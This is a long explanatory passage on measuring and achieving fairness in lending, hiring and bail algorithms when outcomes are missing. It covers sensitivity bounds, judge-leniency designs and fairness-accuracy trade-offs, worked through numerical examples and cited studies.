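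They also tested an ordinary score under different values of Γ. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.637 with Γ=1 and could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 with Γ=1.5. The average squared error was 0.143 with Γ=1 and could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182 with Γ=2.

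The researchers compared accuracy for applicants below and above the median income. With Γ=1, the squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. The two ranges begin to overlap only at Γ=1.69, so unrecorded information could explain this gap only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The lower-income group had no such disadvantage in AUC, which was 0.616 for that group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. The AUC ranges already overlap at Γ=1.25.

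The squared errors also seem too large for a default rate of 2.0%, because scoring everybody zero would give an error of only 0.02. The test data may have contained a much larger share of defaults. If so, the income gap may be a different size among the bank's actual applicants.

### Which fairness criteria are most fragile?

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) measured how easily flawed data can invalidate a fairness check. They considered three problems: missing people or outcomes, outcomes that are poor measures of what matters, and other policies of the same firm that affect outcomes. For example, a lender that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default. Each of the 14 standard datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

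Their method uses only each person's group, outcome and predicted outcome. The analyst draws a causal diagram of the data problem and specifies how large the problem is, such as the share of people missing from the data. A solver then searches for the largest and smallest disparity that these assumptions allow. When the researchers tested classifiers trained to satisfy various fairness criteria, demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity was the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than equalizing either of its two error rates alone, because the researchers measured it by the larger of the two gaps.

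In one test, a classifier satisfied equalized odds on the Adult census data, but its true disparity could be as large as the measure allows if 5% of outcomes were wrong and another 5% of the population was missing. A likely reason is that some groups are small. If only 40 of 1,000 people are qualified women, 5% wrong outcomes, or 50 people, could change the status of all of them.

Lenders and employers are missing far more than 5% of outcomes, but they usually keep the files of people they refused. They can use these to calculate the new policy's decision for every applicant, which narrows the bounds for criteria that depend on outcomes. Fawkes and colleagues' figures are also worst cases, which assume that the errors fall where they do the most damage.

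Extra assumptions can make an audit look more certain than it is. In a test on COMPAS data, researchers assumed that, among defendants in the same group with the same true reoffending outcome, errors in recorded reoffending did not depend on other characteristics. That assumption was enough to determine one of the error rates exactly. The researchers advise analysts to start with few assumptions and add others later, to see which ones produce the result.

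### Hidden causes and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness has a further problem, because hidden factors may be linked to group membership. Suppose group b scores 8 points lower on an employer's test, but 3 of those points are due to a shortage of good schools in the region where many of its members happen to live. Changing someone's group without moving them would change their score by 5 points, so an employer that attributed all 8 to group would overcorrect.

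In 2020, Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a sensitivity analysis for such cases. Valério and colleagues describe it as keeping the causal diagram fixed and varying how strongly the hidden factors are correlated, which gives limits on a policy's counterfactual unfairness.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, used a similar approach on synthetic credit applicants, with direct gender discrimination built into the data. Changing gender along the forbidden paths changed 43% of decisions. When they added a hidden confounder and made it stronger, the lower confidence limit for this share stayed at about 21% or higher. But the analysis did not protect against a mistake in the causal diagram. When they left out the direct arrow from gender to the outcome, the estimate fell to 1% and the audit missed the discrimination.

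The same caution applies to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which calculates bounds for COMPAS. In its analysis, common causes of race and the score account for a difference of 23 to 27 percentage points in the chance of a score above 5. Its causal diagram has no path by which race affects the score, either directly or through other variables, so the analysis assumes those effects are zero instead of estimating them from the data.

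Sometimes the data cannot show whether past decisions were fair. In 1975, Bickel and colleagues examined graduate admissions at Berkeley and rejected the charge of unfairness, assuming no unrecorded confounder. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that the available data, from the six largest departments, cannot settle the question.

### Defending a sensitivity parameter

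Analysts can't confirm a limit such as Γ=2 from the records, because it concerns people whose outcomes nobody observed. They can instead report the value of Γ at which a conclusion fails, such as the 1.69 in the Australian study, and let people who know the lending process judge whether the true value could be that high.

The analyst can use recorded characteristics to judge how much unrecorded information might matter. For example, the analyst can leave out credit history and see how much the estimated odds of approval change. If the change is small, a conclusion that fails only when unrecorded information is much more influential than credit history is fairly secure. But leaving out one characteristic can understate its importance, because others in the file carry some of the same information. The file may contain no such substitutes for what a loan officer learned by talking with an applicant.

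Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, made this kind of comparison in a study of who received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug. They found racial inequity that hidden confounders could not explain, even if those confounders were as strong as important recorded characteristics. They also had data from before the drug was available, which show how patients fared without it when doctors were not yet choosing who received it. Employers and lenders rarely have comparable data. A lender would need records from a period in which it approved everyone.

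A lender that has made some loans at random, as Monedo did in Spain, can check its limit by comparing those borrowers with ordinary borrowers who have the same files. It should check each group separately, because its officers may have judged one group more accurately than another.

### What a cautious policy gives up

Once the analyst has set the limits, a decision-maker can choose the policy with the best worst case. For the earlier lender, a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, so lending is profitable only if the default rate is below 1/7, or about 14%. Among approved applicants, the default rate is 10% for both salaried and self-employed borrowers. Past lenders approved 90% of salaried applicants but only 10% of self-employed ones, and refused applicants may be up to twice as likely to default as approved ones.

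The highest possible default rate is 0.9·10% + 0.1·20% = 11% for salaried applicants and 0.1·10% + 0.9·20% = 19% for self-employed ones. The cautious lender accepts the salaried applicants and refuses the self-employed. If there was no unrecorded confounder, it gives up an average profit of 0.30 per self-employed applicant, counting the profit on a repaid loan as 1, but it avoids a possible average loss of 0.33.

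The two kinds of borrower had the same repayment record. The cautious policy treats them differently because past lenders seldom approved the self-employed. A group that lenders used to exclude can therefore stay excluded for lack of evidence. The lender can reduce this effect by counting the refusal of a good borrower as a loss. Rambachan and colleagues show that the rule with the best worst-case result then uses a weighted average of the highest and lowest possible default rates, instead of the highest alone.

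Requiring fairness in the worst case can also rule out a policy that is actually fair. In the example where the gap in true positive rates could be up to 6 points, a lender that allowed at most 5 could not select people by credit score in this way, even if the true gap was zero. A lottery among all applicants would meet this limit whatever the missing outcomes are.

Judging only whether a new policy beats the current one, the question in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, involves less uncertainty. If the new policy would approve 10 of 40 refused applicants, only those 10 missing outcomes affect the difference in profit, because the other 30 get no loan under either policy.

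A policy can also assign some cases to human experts and the rest to an algorithm. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* uses the marginal sensitivity model to learn such a policy. Deferring to experts makes sense if their unrecorded information helps them predict outcomes. But if their impressions are mostly prejudice, sending them the uncertain cases means that prejudice most affects the applicants whose records are least informative.

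## Can differences between judges stand in for the missing outcomes?

Court records often identify the judge who decided each case. If cases are assigned roughly at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained. Those people's behavior after release helps fill the gap in the strict judge's records, even if both judges relied on unrecorded impressions. Researchers have used such differences to compare algorithms with judges in New York City, and to build a risk score that treats Black and white defendants alike on average if they would behave alike after release. No judge releases everyone, so the method still needs an assumption about the people whom even lenient judges detain.

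The alternative is to fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tried this in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. They trained three kinds of model to predict who would fail to appear in court, and handled detained defendants' missing outcomes in five ways, from assuming that all would have appeared to assuming that none would. The choice of method changed the predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. Testing on cases with known outcomes could not show which method was best, because all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Before training, the researchers deleted the magistrate's identity, which an analyst would need to compare judges, because they considered it irrelevant to whether a defendant would appear.

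### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of four judges.

| Judge | Released | Released and committed misconduct | Misconduct rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 144 | 24% |
| B | 700 | 182 | 26% |
| C | 800 | 224 | 28% |
| D | 900 | 270 | 30% |

The misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the release rate. If that pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see a misconduct rate of 32%, so 68% of all defendants are qualified. The overall rate among released defendants is 27%. The difference implies that 46% of the 1,000 people the four judges detained would have committed misconduct.

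An analyst who doesn't trust the straight line can still use judge D's cases. Of D's 1,000 defendants, 270 committed misconduct and 100 were in jail, so the misconduct rate for all 1,000 is between 27% and 37%. Judge A's records alone would give a range of 14% to 54%. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, D's narrower range can be applied to the defendants of all four judges.

The same extrapolation can estimate a true positive rate. Suppose a new policy would release only defendants with no previous conviction. Among the people each judge released, the share who are qualified and have no previous conviction is 60% for A, 57% for B, 54% for C and 51% for D. Extending the line gives 48% for all defendants. Dividing this by the 68% of all defendants who are qualified gives a true positive rate of 71%, compared with 76% in the records of released people. Repeating the calculation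 for each racial group gives the gap in true positive rates that equal opportunity limits.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the assigned judge as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects who gets selected but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For this to work, judges must differ in how readily they release similar people. Among defendants with the same records, assignment must be unrelated to any unrecorded factor that predicts the outcome. The release decision must also be the only way the judge affects the recorded outcome.

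### Early comparisons of algorithms and judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called *contraction*, which uses only known outcomes and so avoids estimating the missing ones. It starts with the people a lenient judge released and has an algorithm detain those it rates riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. In the example, the algorithm would detain 100 of the 900 people D released, to match C's release rate. If 60 of those 100 had committed misconduct, 210 cases of misconduct would remain, compared with 224 for C. The researchers also tested contraction on data from health care and insurance.

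Contraction cannot test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also tests the algorithm together with that judge. D has already detained 100 people, perhaps because of their manner, and an algorithm working alone might have released some of them.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied whether machine learning could improve bail decisions. They used the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges as one of several ways to deal with missing outcomes. In a policy simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

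Judges' mistakes may explain some of this potential gain. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

An algorithm can produce smaller disparities than judges do and still give different scores to people who would behave the same way. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), both a sophisticated machine-learning model and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants in New York, although neither model's training data included race.

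### Where the gap in risk scores comes from

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025), the same three economists then worked out how to remove this discrimination. They studied 567,687 New York City cases decided by 265 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. The judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Among those released, 27% of white and 34% of Black defendants committed misconduct, which the study defines as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

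A defendant's *misconduct potential* is what they would do if released, or 1−Y in the notation used for selection policies. Let R be the risk score, and let A be 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. The measure of discrimination is Δ in the regression

R = α + Δ·A + φ·(1−Y) + error.

If Δ is 0.025, Black defendants' scores are on average 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This resembles equalized odds, but it compares average scores instead of decisions. Δ also combines the gap among defendants who would behave well with the gap among those who would not, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. For example, Δ could be zero if Black defendants scored higher than white defendants in the first group and lower in the second.

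Arnold and colleagues consider linear scores, which multiply each recorded characteristic X_k by a weight β_k and add the results. For each characteristic, they define Γ_k as the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The discrimination in the score is then

Δ = Σ Γ_k·β_k.

Suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because police and prosecutors have treated them more harshly. If a conviction adds 10 points to the risk score, this adds 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points to the racial gap in scores. An input with zero weight in the score adds nothing to the gap, however much it differs between groups.

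The study's conventional model is a linear regression fitted to released defendants, with 12 inputs covering sex, age, criminal history and the current charge. All 12 inputs differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, although the evidence was weaker for drug charges. Most of these differences raised Black defendants' scores. The total gap was 2.5 points, or about 8%.

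### Adjusting the inputs

To remove the gap, the researchers subtract Γ_k from each input for Black defendants:

adjusted X_k = X_k − Γ_k·A.

In the example, a felony conviction counts as 0.92 instead of 1 for a Black defendant, and no conviction counts as −0.08 instead of 0. The adjusted inputs no longer differ on average between groups with the same misconduct potential, so any linear score based on them has a Δ of zero. The final step fits new weights to predict misconduct from the adjusted inputs.

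A more common adjustment removes the whole average difference between races from each input, ignoring misconduct potential. If the groups differ in how often they would commit misconduct, this adjustment generally leaves a gap between people of different races who would behave the same way.

Once the weights are fixed, adjusting the inputs lowers every Black defendant's score by the same amount, Σ Γ_k·β_k. A court could get the same decisions by setting a different cutoff for each race, and using race explicitly carries a legal risk. The researchers tested two other methods. One subtracts the measured gap directly from Black defendants' scores. The other chooses weights whose contributions to the gap cancel out. If race is not an input, the second method requires race for training but not for scoring a defendant.

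### The few averages that need extrapolation

These calculations would be straightforward if everyone's outcome were known. But because the score is linear, the researchers do not have to fill in an outcome for each detained person. With 12 inputs, they need only 14 numbers: the average of misconduct potential, the average of its product with race, and the average of its product with each input. The court's files supply everything else, including how race and the inputs vary together among all defendants.

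The researchers calculate each judge's release rate and the 14 averages among the defendants that judge released, allowing for differences between courtrooms and times. They plot each average against the judges' release rates and extend the curve to 100%. Their main method, a local linear regression, gives the most weight to judges with high release rates. Some judges released 85% or more of their defendants, so the curve does not have to extend very far.

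### Is better accuracy a free lunch?

The adjusted model eliminated the racial gap and reduced mean squared error by 12.1% compared with the conventional model. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch" because both fairness and accuracy improved. But the adjusted model differs from the conventional one in two ways, and they also report the results of correcting only the missing outcomes.

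| Model | Racial gap in scores, given misconduct potential | Mean squared error (conventional = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fitted to released defendants | 2.5 points | 100 |
| Corrected for missing outcomes | 2.7 points | about 87.5 |
| Corrected, with adjusted inputs | 0 | 87.9 |

Correcting for missing outcomes produced the whole gain in accuracy but barely changed the racial gap. The fairness adjustment then removed the gap and reduced the accuracy gain by about 0.4 points. A court that already had the corrected model would therefore see roughly half a percent more error if it added the fairness adjustment.

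The fairness adjustment also worked almost as well without the correction. When the researchers used only released defendants to adjust the conventional model, the remaining gap was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, depending on the method. In the earlier lending example, by contrast, adjusting a policy on approved borrowers created a gap among applicants. Selection in New York apparently did not distort the comparison between races much, but the researchers needed the differences between judges to find that out.

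The 12.5% gain is less secure than it appears in the table, because the researchers calculated each model's error from the same extrapolated averages they used to fit the corrected model. Calculated this way, the corrected model's error is by construction the lowest that any linear score on these inputs can have, so the model would look more accurate than the conventional one even if the extrapolation were wrong.

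The size of the gain also implies a large change in the scores. For a linear model fitted in this way, the reduction in mean squared error equals the average squared difference between the old and new scores. A 12.5% reduction from the conventional model's error of 0.24 is 0.03, so the two scores typically differ by the square root of 0.03, or about 17 percentage points, compared with an average conventional score of 33%. The best check would be to compare both scores with the outcomes of defendants released at random, but the study did not have those outcomes.

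### How random was the assignment?

New York's courts assigned cases to judges by a rotating schedule. Supervising judges allocated day and night shifts. Judges could ask for particular shifts, but the judge on duty still varied among otherwise similar shifts. The researchers assume that cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year were assigned to judges at random.

They tested whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted the leniency of their judge. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.12 for all defendants, 0.45 for white defendants and 0.09 for Black defendants, so it did not reject random assignment at the usual 5% level. The individual differences were tiny. For instance, defendants who had missed court before got judges whose release rates were about 0.03 percentage points lower. The test cannot cover characteristics that nobody recorded.

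Even when cases are randomly assigned, judges can affect outcomes through the conditions they set as well as the decision to release. One judge may release a defendant without conditions, while another may require money that the defendant loses by missing court. Both count as releases, but the second defendant has an extra reason to return. If lenient judges set different conditions from strict ones, the extrapolation mixes the effect of those conditions with differences in who was released. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier studies to support their assumption that the effect of the conditions is negligible.

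### What can go wrong with the extrapolation?

Many studies that compare judges assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* explains how judges who observe or interpret evidence differently can violate even a weaker, averaged version of this condition. Arnold and colleagues' method doesn't require monotonicity, but it does require that the curve through the judges' averages gives the right value when extended to a release rate of 100%.

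That can fail if lenient judges are also better at recognizing risk. Suppose C and D in the example were so skilled that only 26% and 27% of the people they released committed misconduct. The best-fitting straight line through the four judges' rates would then predict a rate of 28% for all defendants, but the true rate would still be 32%.

The New York results depended partly on the shape of the curve. The conventional model's racial gap was 2.4 points with a straight line, 2.5 with the main method and 2.7 with a quadratic curve, so the finding of discrimination is fairly robust. The gap varied more for the model corrected for missing outcomes, at 2.1, 2.7 and 4.2 points respectively. The adjusted model's gap was zero every time, but only because each calculation used the same averages to remove the gap and to measure it.

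Chen and colleagues prove what it takes to avoid choosing a curve. Let Z be a number that identifies the judge. Under their condition,

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Cov(S·Y, Z | X=x) / Cov(S, Z | X=x).

With two judges, this is the difference in the number of released people with good outcomes divided by the difference in the number released. D released 300 more people than A and had 174 more good outcomes, so if everyone in the example has the same file, the formula gives 58%. This is lower than the true share of qualified defendants, 68%, because the extra people D released were riskier than average. The formula is correct only if, among people with the same file, how much a person's release depends on the judge is unrelated to how likely that person is to behave well. This condition fails when judges release the safest people first. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses,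 and also derive the tightest bounds that hold without it. Their learning method can use either the formula or the bounds.

### Scores, decisions and arrests

The restriction to linear scores is less limiting in bail than elsewhere because the most widely used pretrial risk scores are linear. For a more complex model, an analyst can still measure the average gap and subtract it from one group's scores. Correcting the model itself for missing outcomes is harder because the 14 averages do not determine how a complex model should combine its inputs.

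Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal decisions, because one group may have more people just above the cutoff for detention. Arnold and colleagues therefore checked what would happen if a court detained everyone above a cutoff. At New York's average detention rate, a court following the conventional model would release Black defendants about 5% less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. With adjusted inputs, the differences were relatively small across a range of cutoffs.

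A more basic problem is the definition of misconduct. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe New York judges as basing decisions on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Arnold and colleagues also count a new arrest as misconduct. The conventional model's racial gap fell from 2.5 to 1.1 points when they used only failure to appear, and to 2.4 points when they used only new arrests.

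The court observes missed hearings directly, but arrests also reflect any bias in policing. If police are stricter with Black people, a Black defendant offends less than a white defendant with the same chance of a new arrest. In that case, giving them equal scores leaves some discrimination in place, and the measured gap of 2.5 points is too small.

Adding inputs may make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges the common view that more data can only improve a risk score. For example, a defendant's address may help predict arrests because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, but make the score worse at predicting who commits crimes. Random assignment of judges cannot correct this, because the arrests in a lenient judge's records are made by the same police.

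### Comparable differences in lending and hiring

Arnold and colleagues suggest using their method for lending and hiring, among other decisions. Of these two, lending is closer to bail if the lender sends each new application to whichever loan officer is free. Comparing officers is unfair if they specialize in certain customers or choose their own cases. The comparison is also unfair if officers manage the loans they approve, because their help may affect repayment.

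The share of applicants who get a loan also matters. If the most generous officer approves only 40%, extending a line from there to 100% depends much more on the line's assumed shape than extending it from 85% would.

Many lenders now use a single algorithm for all applications, so they have no officers to compare. Arnold and colleagues note that other sources of nearly random variation could be used instead, such as a change in policy or prices. A lender can also approve some applications at random, as Monedo did. This removes the need to extrapolate but leads to more defaults.

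Hiring managers rarely receive applicants at random, and they often supervise and rate the people they hire, so the manager directly affects the recorded outcome. They also hire only a small share of applicants. If the most generous manager hires only 5%, we can learn very little by comparing managers about how the other 95% would have performed.

Differences between recruiters may be more useful at the résumé stage. A large firm might assign résumés to recruiters in order of arrival, and some recruiters might pass half of theirs on for interview. The firm could use those recruiters' records to learn how applicants rejected by stricter recruiters would have done at interview. It would still have to hire some applicants like these to learn how they would have performed in the job.

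## How much accuracy does group fairness cost?

A fair policy can make fewer mistakes than an employer's current policy but more than the most accurate policy available. To distinguish these two comparisons, we can use the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. A policy is on this frontier if every alternative that improves fairness or either group's accuracy worsens at least one of the other two measures. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) measure accuracy by each group's error and unfairness by the difference between the two groups' errors. For now, we assume that everyone's outcome is known.

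### Compared with which policy?

An employer has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group a and 200 in group b, and half of each group is qualified. Everyone takes a written test and does a trial task. The test is wrong about 10% of group a and 30% of group b, while the task is wrong about 30% of group a and 10% of group b. Their errors are independent, and as common for qualified people as for unqualified ones. The employer doesn't know anyone's group, so when the two results disagree it has to decide which to trust. At present it selects from a random half of the applicants using only the test, and from the other half by lottery.

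| Policy | Error in group a | Error in group b | Gap (points) | Mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 30% | 40% | 10 | 320 |
| Trust the test | 10% | 30% | 20 | 140 |
| Toss a coin when the results disagree | 20% | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| Trust the task | 30% | 10% | 20 | 260 |

On a graph with group a's error on the horizontal axis and group b's on the vertical axis, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 30), where the employer trusts the test, to (30, 10), where it trusts the task. The coin toss is at the midpoint, (20, 20). The present policy is above and to the right of the frontier.

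Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on which policy it is compared with. Moving from the present policy to the coin toss closes the gap and prevents 120 mistakes. But an employer that cared only about the number of mistakes would trust the test and make 140, which is 60 fewer than with the coin toss. Similarly, in Jia and colleagues' simulation, the fair policies were 8 percentage points more precise than the past policy but 18 points less precise than policies with no fairness limit.

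### Separate cutoffs and their cost in Broward County

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) compared the best policy under a fairness constraint with the best policy without one. Its model of bail assumes that detaining any defendant does the same amount of harm, measured in violent crimes. The best unconstrained policy therefore applies a single risk cutoff to all defendants, which is also one common understanding of equal treatment.

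Demographic parity requires the court to release the same share of each group, and the court does best by releasing the safest people in each group first. If one group has more high-risk members, the court will have to release riskier people from that group to reach the same share, so that group's risk cutoff will be higher.

The argument for equal opportunity also involves swapping people within a group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk and releases eighteen people from the same group with a 50% risk. Nine people in each set would commit no violent crime, so if the court swaps the two sets, it wrongly detains as many people as before and the group's true positive rate stays the same. The court now detains eight more people and prevents eight more violent crimes. Any policy without a single cutoff in each group allows such a swap, and the cutoffs that equalize the true positive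 rates usually differ between groups.

The researchers estimated the loss from the fairness constraints using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained a risk model that did not use race and required every policy to detain 30% of defendants. The table compares each constrained policy with the best unconstrained one. Low-risk detainees are people whom the unconstrained policy would release.

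| Constraint | Low-risk people among detainees | Increase in violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal opportunity | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without a fairness constraint, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Closing that 18-point gap would raise violent reoffending by about 7%. Allowing a gap of a few points would raise it by less.

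These figures do not show whether a fair policy would do worse than Broward County's judges, because the study did not compare the policies with the judges' decisions. The calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful and leaves out long-term effects, such as those on a detainee's later life.

The conflict would remain even if two groups had the same average risk. If one group had more people at very high risk, a single cutoff would detain more people from that group.

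### When does fairness make both groups worse off?

Liang and colleagues show that the shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are *group-balanced* or *group-skewed*. Each group's best policy is the one that gives that group the lowest possible error. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best policy, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both policies.

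The hiring example is balanced because group a does better when the employer relies on the test, and group b does better when the employer relies on the task. Along the frontier, the employer can reduce one group's error only by raising the other's. Concern for fairness could not justify a policy that raises both groups' errors.

A lending example with numbers from Liang and colleagues is skewed. Half of the applicants in each group would repay. In group a, everyone who would repay has a good credit score and nobody else does. In group b, 60% of those who would repay have a good score, but so do 40% of those who would not. Lending only to applicants with a good score gives an error rate of 0% in group a and 40% in group b, and no policy has a lower error rate for either group.

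If the lender can't use group membership, it can narrow the gap only by ignoring the score for some applications. Deciding half of the applications by lottery raises the two groups' error rates from 0% and 40% to 25% and 45%, and deciding all of them by lottery raises both to 50%. The frontier now slopes upwards from (0, 40) to (50, 50), so every step towards equality increases the error rate in both groups.

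The published version of the paper, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that reducing both groups' accuracy for fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means only that somebody who values both accuracy and fairness could consistently choose it. Some people have such preferences. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of participants chose more equal payoffs even when another division would have made some people better off and nobody worse off.

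The researchers checked two health datasets. One covers 48,784 hospital patients and is used to predict who will have more than six chronic illnesses the following year. The algorithm most accurate for Black patients had error rates of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The algorithm most accurate for white patients had error rates of 4.9% for Black patients and 1.8% for white patients. White patients had the lower error rate both times, so the inputs are skewed. However, a rule that predicts that nobody will be so ill has error rates of about 6% for Black patients and 2% for white patients. Much of the gap therefore comes from severe illness being more common among Black patients, and the conclusion might change under another measure of error.

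The second dataset has 101,766 records of diabetes patients, and the task is to predict who will return to hospital. The error rate was about 39% for both women and men, whichever group the algorithm was designed to serve best, so there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

### What does banning an input do?

A regulator often cannot choose a lender's algorithm, but it can ban an input, round it or add random noise to it. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, reported applicants' test scores to the law school's admissions committee in bands instead of exact numbers.

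If the employer in the hiring example learns each applicant's group, it can rely on the test for group a and the task for group b, which gives an error of 10% in each group. This is better than any policy on the earlier frontier, and at least as fair. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever inputs are balanced in the strict sense, as they are here, banning the use of group membership is a mistake, however much weight the regulator puts on fairness. The proof assumes that the regulator could instead blur the inputs in any way it likes, including differently for each group.

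In the lending example, by contrast, a regulator that cares only about equal errors and can't use group membership would ban the credit score. The lender would then have to guess, with an error of 50% in both groups. If the regulator could use group membership, it would blur the score for group a only, until the error was 40% in both groups. When group membership is available, it is a mistake for any regulator to ban another input that would change the best decision for some people in each group.

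The researchers apply this result to university admissions. If a university isn't allowed to consider race, someone who cares enough about equal errors across groups may want it to ignore test scores too.

Equalizing the errors at 40% raises group a's error from zero without lowering group b's. This is typical of policies that can treat the groups separately. Everywhere on the frontier, the group with the higher error already has its lowest possible error, so the errors can only be made more equal by raising the other group's.

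### The fairest of the efficient policies

The rule in *Fair Policy Targeting* avoids that result by considering fairness only among efficient policies. Suppose a training programme has 60 places for two groups of 100 people each, and a place is worth 2 points to a member of group a and 1 point to a member of group b. Giving nobody a place would make the groups' average benefits equal but waste all the places. Under the rule, the planner must fill every place and then choose the fairest division, which is 20 places for group a and 40 for group b. Both groups then have an average benefit of 0.4.

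The search for the fairest policy determines how much each group's welfare counts, so the planner does not have to announce these weights in advance, which would be hard to defend in public. The resulting policy is never less fair than one that maximizes welfare with fixed weights.

Applied to errors instead of benefits, the rule would select the coin toss in the hiring example. In the lending example, it would follow the credit score and leave the 40-point gap in place, because every fairer policy harms somebody without helping anyone. It would reject even a policy that closed the whole gap but added one mistake in each group. People who would accept that trade need the wider frontier that Liang and colleagues describe.

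### When can a constraint improve accuracy?

A fairness constraint can't make a policy more accurate than the best unconstrained one if we judge both by the outcomes used to choose them, because the unconstrained search already includes every fair policy. The constraint can improve true accuracy if the recorded outcomes are wrong.

Suppose a firm has enough posts to hire everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, meaning they would perform well. Groups a and b each have 200 applicants. In each group, 80 of the 100 applicants with strong files are qualified, as are 60 of the 100 with average files. But managers rate a quarter of group b's qualified workers as poor, so according to the ratings, only 60 of its strong applicants and 45 of its average applicants are qualified. Without a fairness constraint, the firm therefore hires everyone from group a but only the strong applicants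 from group b. Under demographic parity, it makes the fewest mistakes, as measured by the ratings, if it hires everyone.

| Policy | Mistakes according to the ratings | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 145 | 140 |
| Demographic parity | 155 | 120 |

The constraint prevents 20 mistakes, although it seems to add 10. If the ratings were accurate, the middle column would be correct and the constraint would add 10 mistakes. The records are the same in both cases, so an employer that expects a constraint to improve accuracy needs other evidence that its ratings are biased. Similarly, part of the loss estimated for Broward County may not be real if the arrest data used to estimate it reflect biased policing.

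Correcting the ratings would be better than adding a constraint. Both lead the firm to hire everyone in this example, but correcting the ratings can also fix mistakes that a constraint leaves in place. If managers mark down only members of group b who have a foreign accent, a firm with fewer posts could hire equal shares of both groups and still pass over the good workers with accents.

### Noisy credit files

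Information can also be unbiased but less precise for one group. For example, a lender has little information about a person who has seldom borrowed and so has a thin credit file. Liang and colleagues prove that inputs are group-skewed if they have the same meaning in both groups but predict one group's outcomes less precisely, and if error is measured as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

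The lender described earlier loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people with at least an 86% chance of repaying. Suppose half of group b has a 95% chance of repaying and the other half has a 65% chance, but their files contain too little information to tell them apart. The lender therefore gives everyone in the group the average estimate of 80% and refuses them all.

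A constraint could make the lender approve half of the group at random. Counting the profit on a repaid loan as 1, the lender would lose an average of 0.4 per loan, and 20% of the borrowers would default. With information that separated the safer half from the riskier half, such as records of rent payments, the lender could approve the same number of people and earn an average of 0.65 per loan, with only 5% of the borrowers defaulting. The information is worth buying if it costs less than the difference of 1.05 per loan.

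More information about applicants can lead to fewer loans. Suppose 90% of a group would repay, and a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 85%. A lender that knew too little to tell members of the group apart would approve everyone. Information that split the group into one half with a 98% chance of repaying and another with an 82% chance would make lending more accurate, but the second half would lose their loans.

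A group can also have a larger error without having noisier files. In the Australian loan data that Rambachan and colleagues studied, the credit score had a larger squared error for lower-income applicants but was slightly better at ranking them by risk. Squared error tends to be larger when the chance of default is closer to 50%, so the gap may come from different default rates. A lender should check this before paying for more data.

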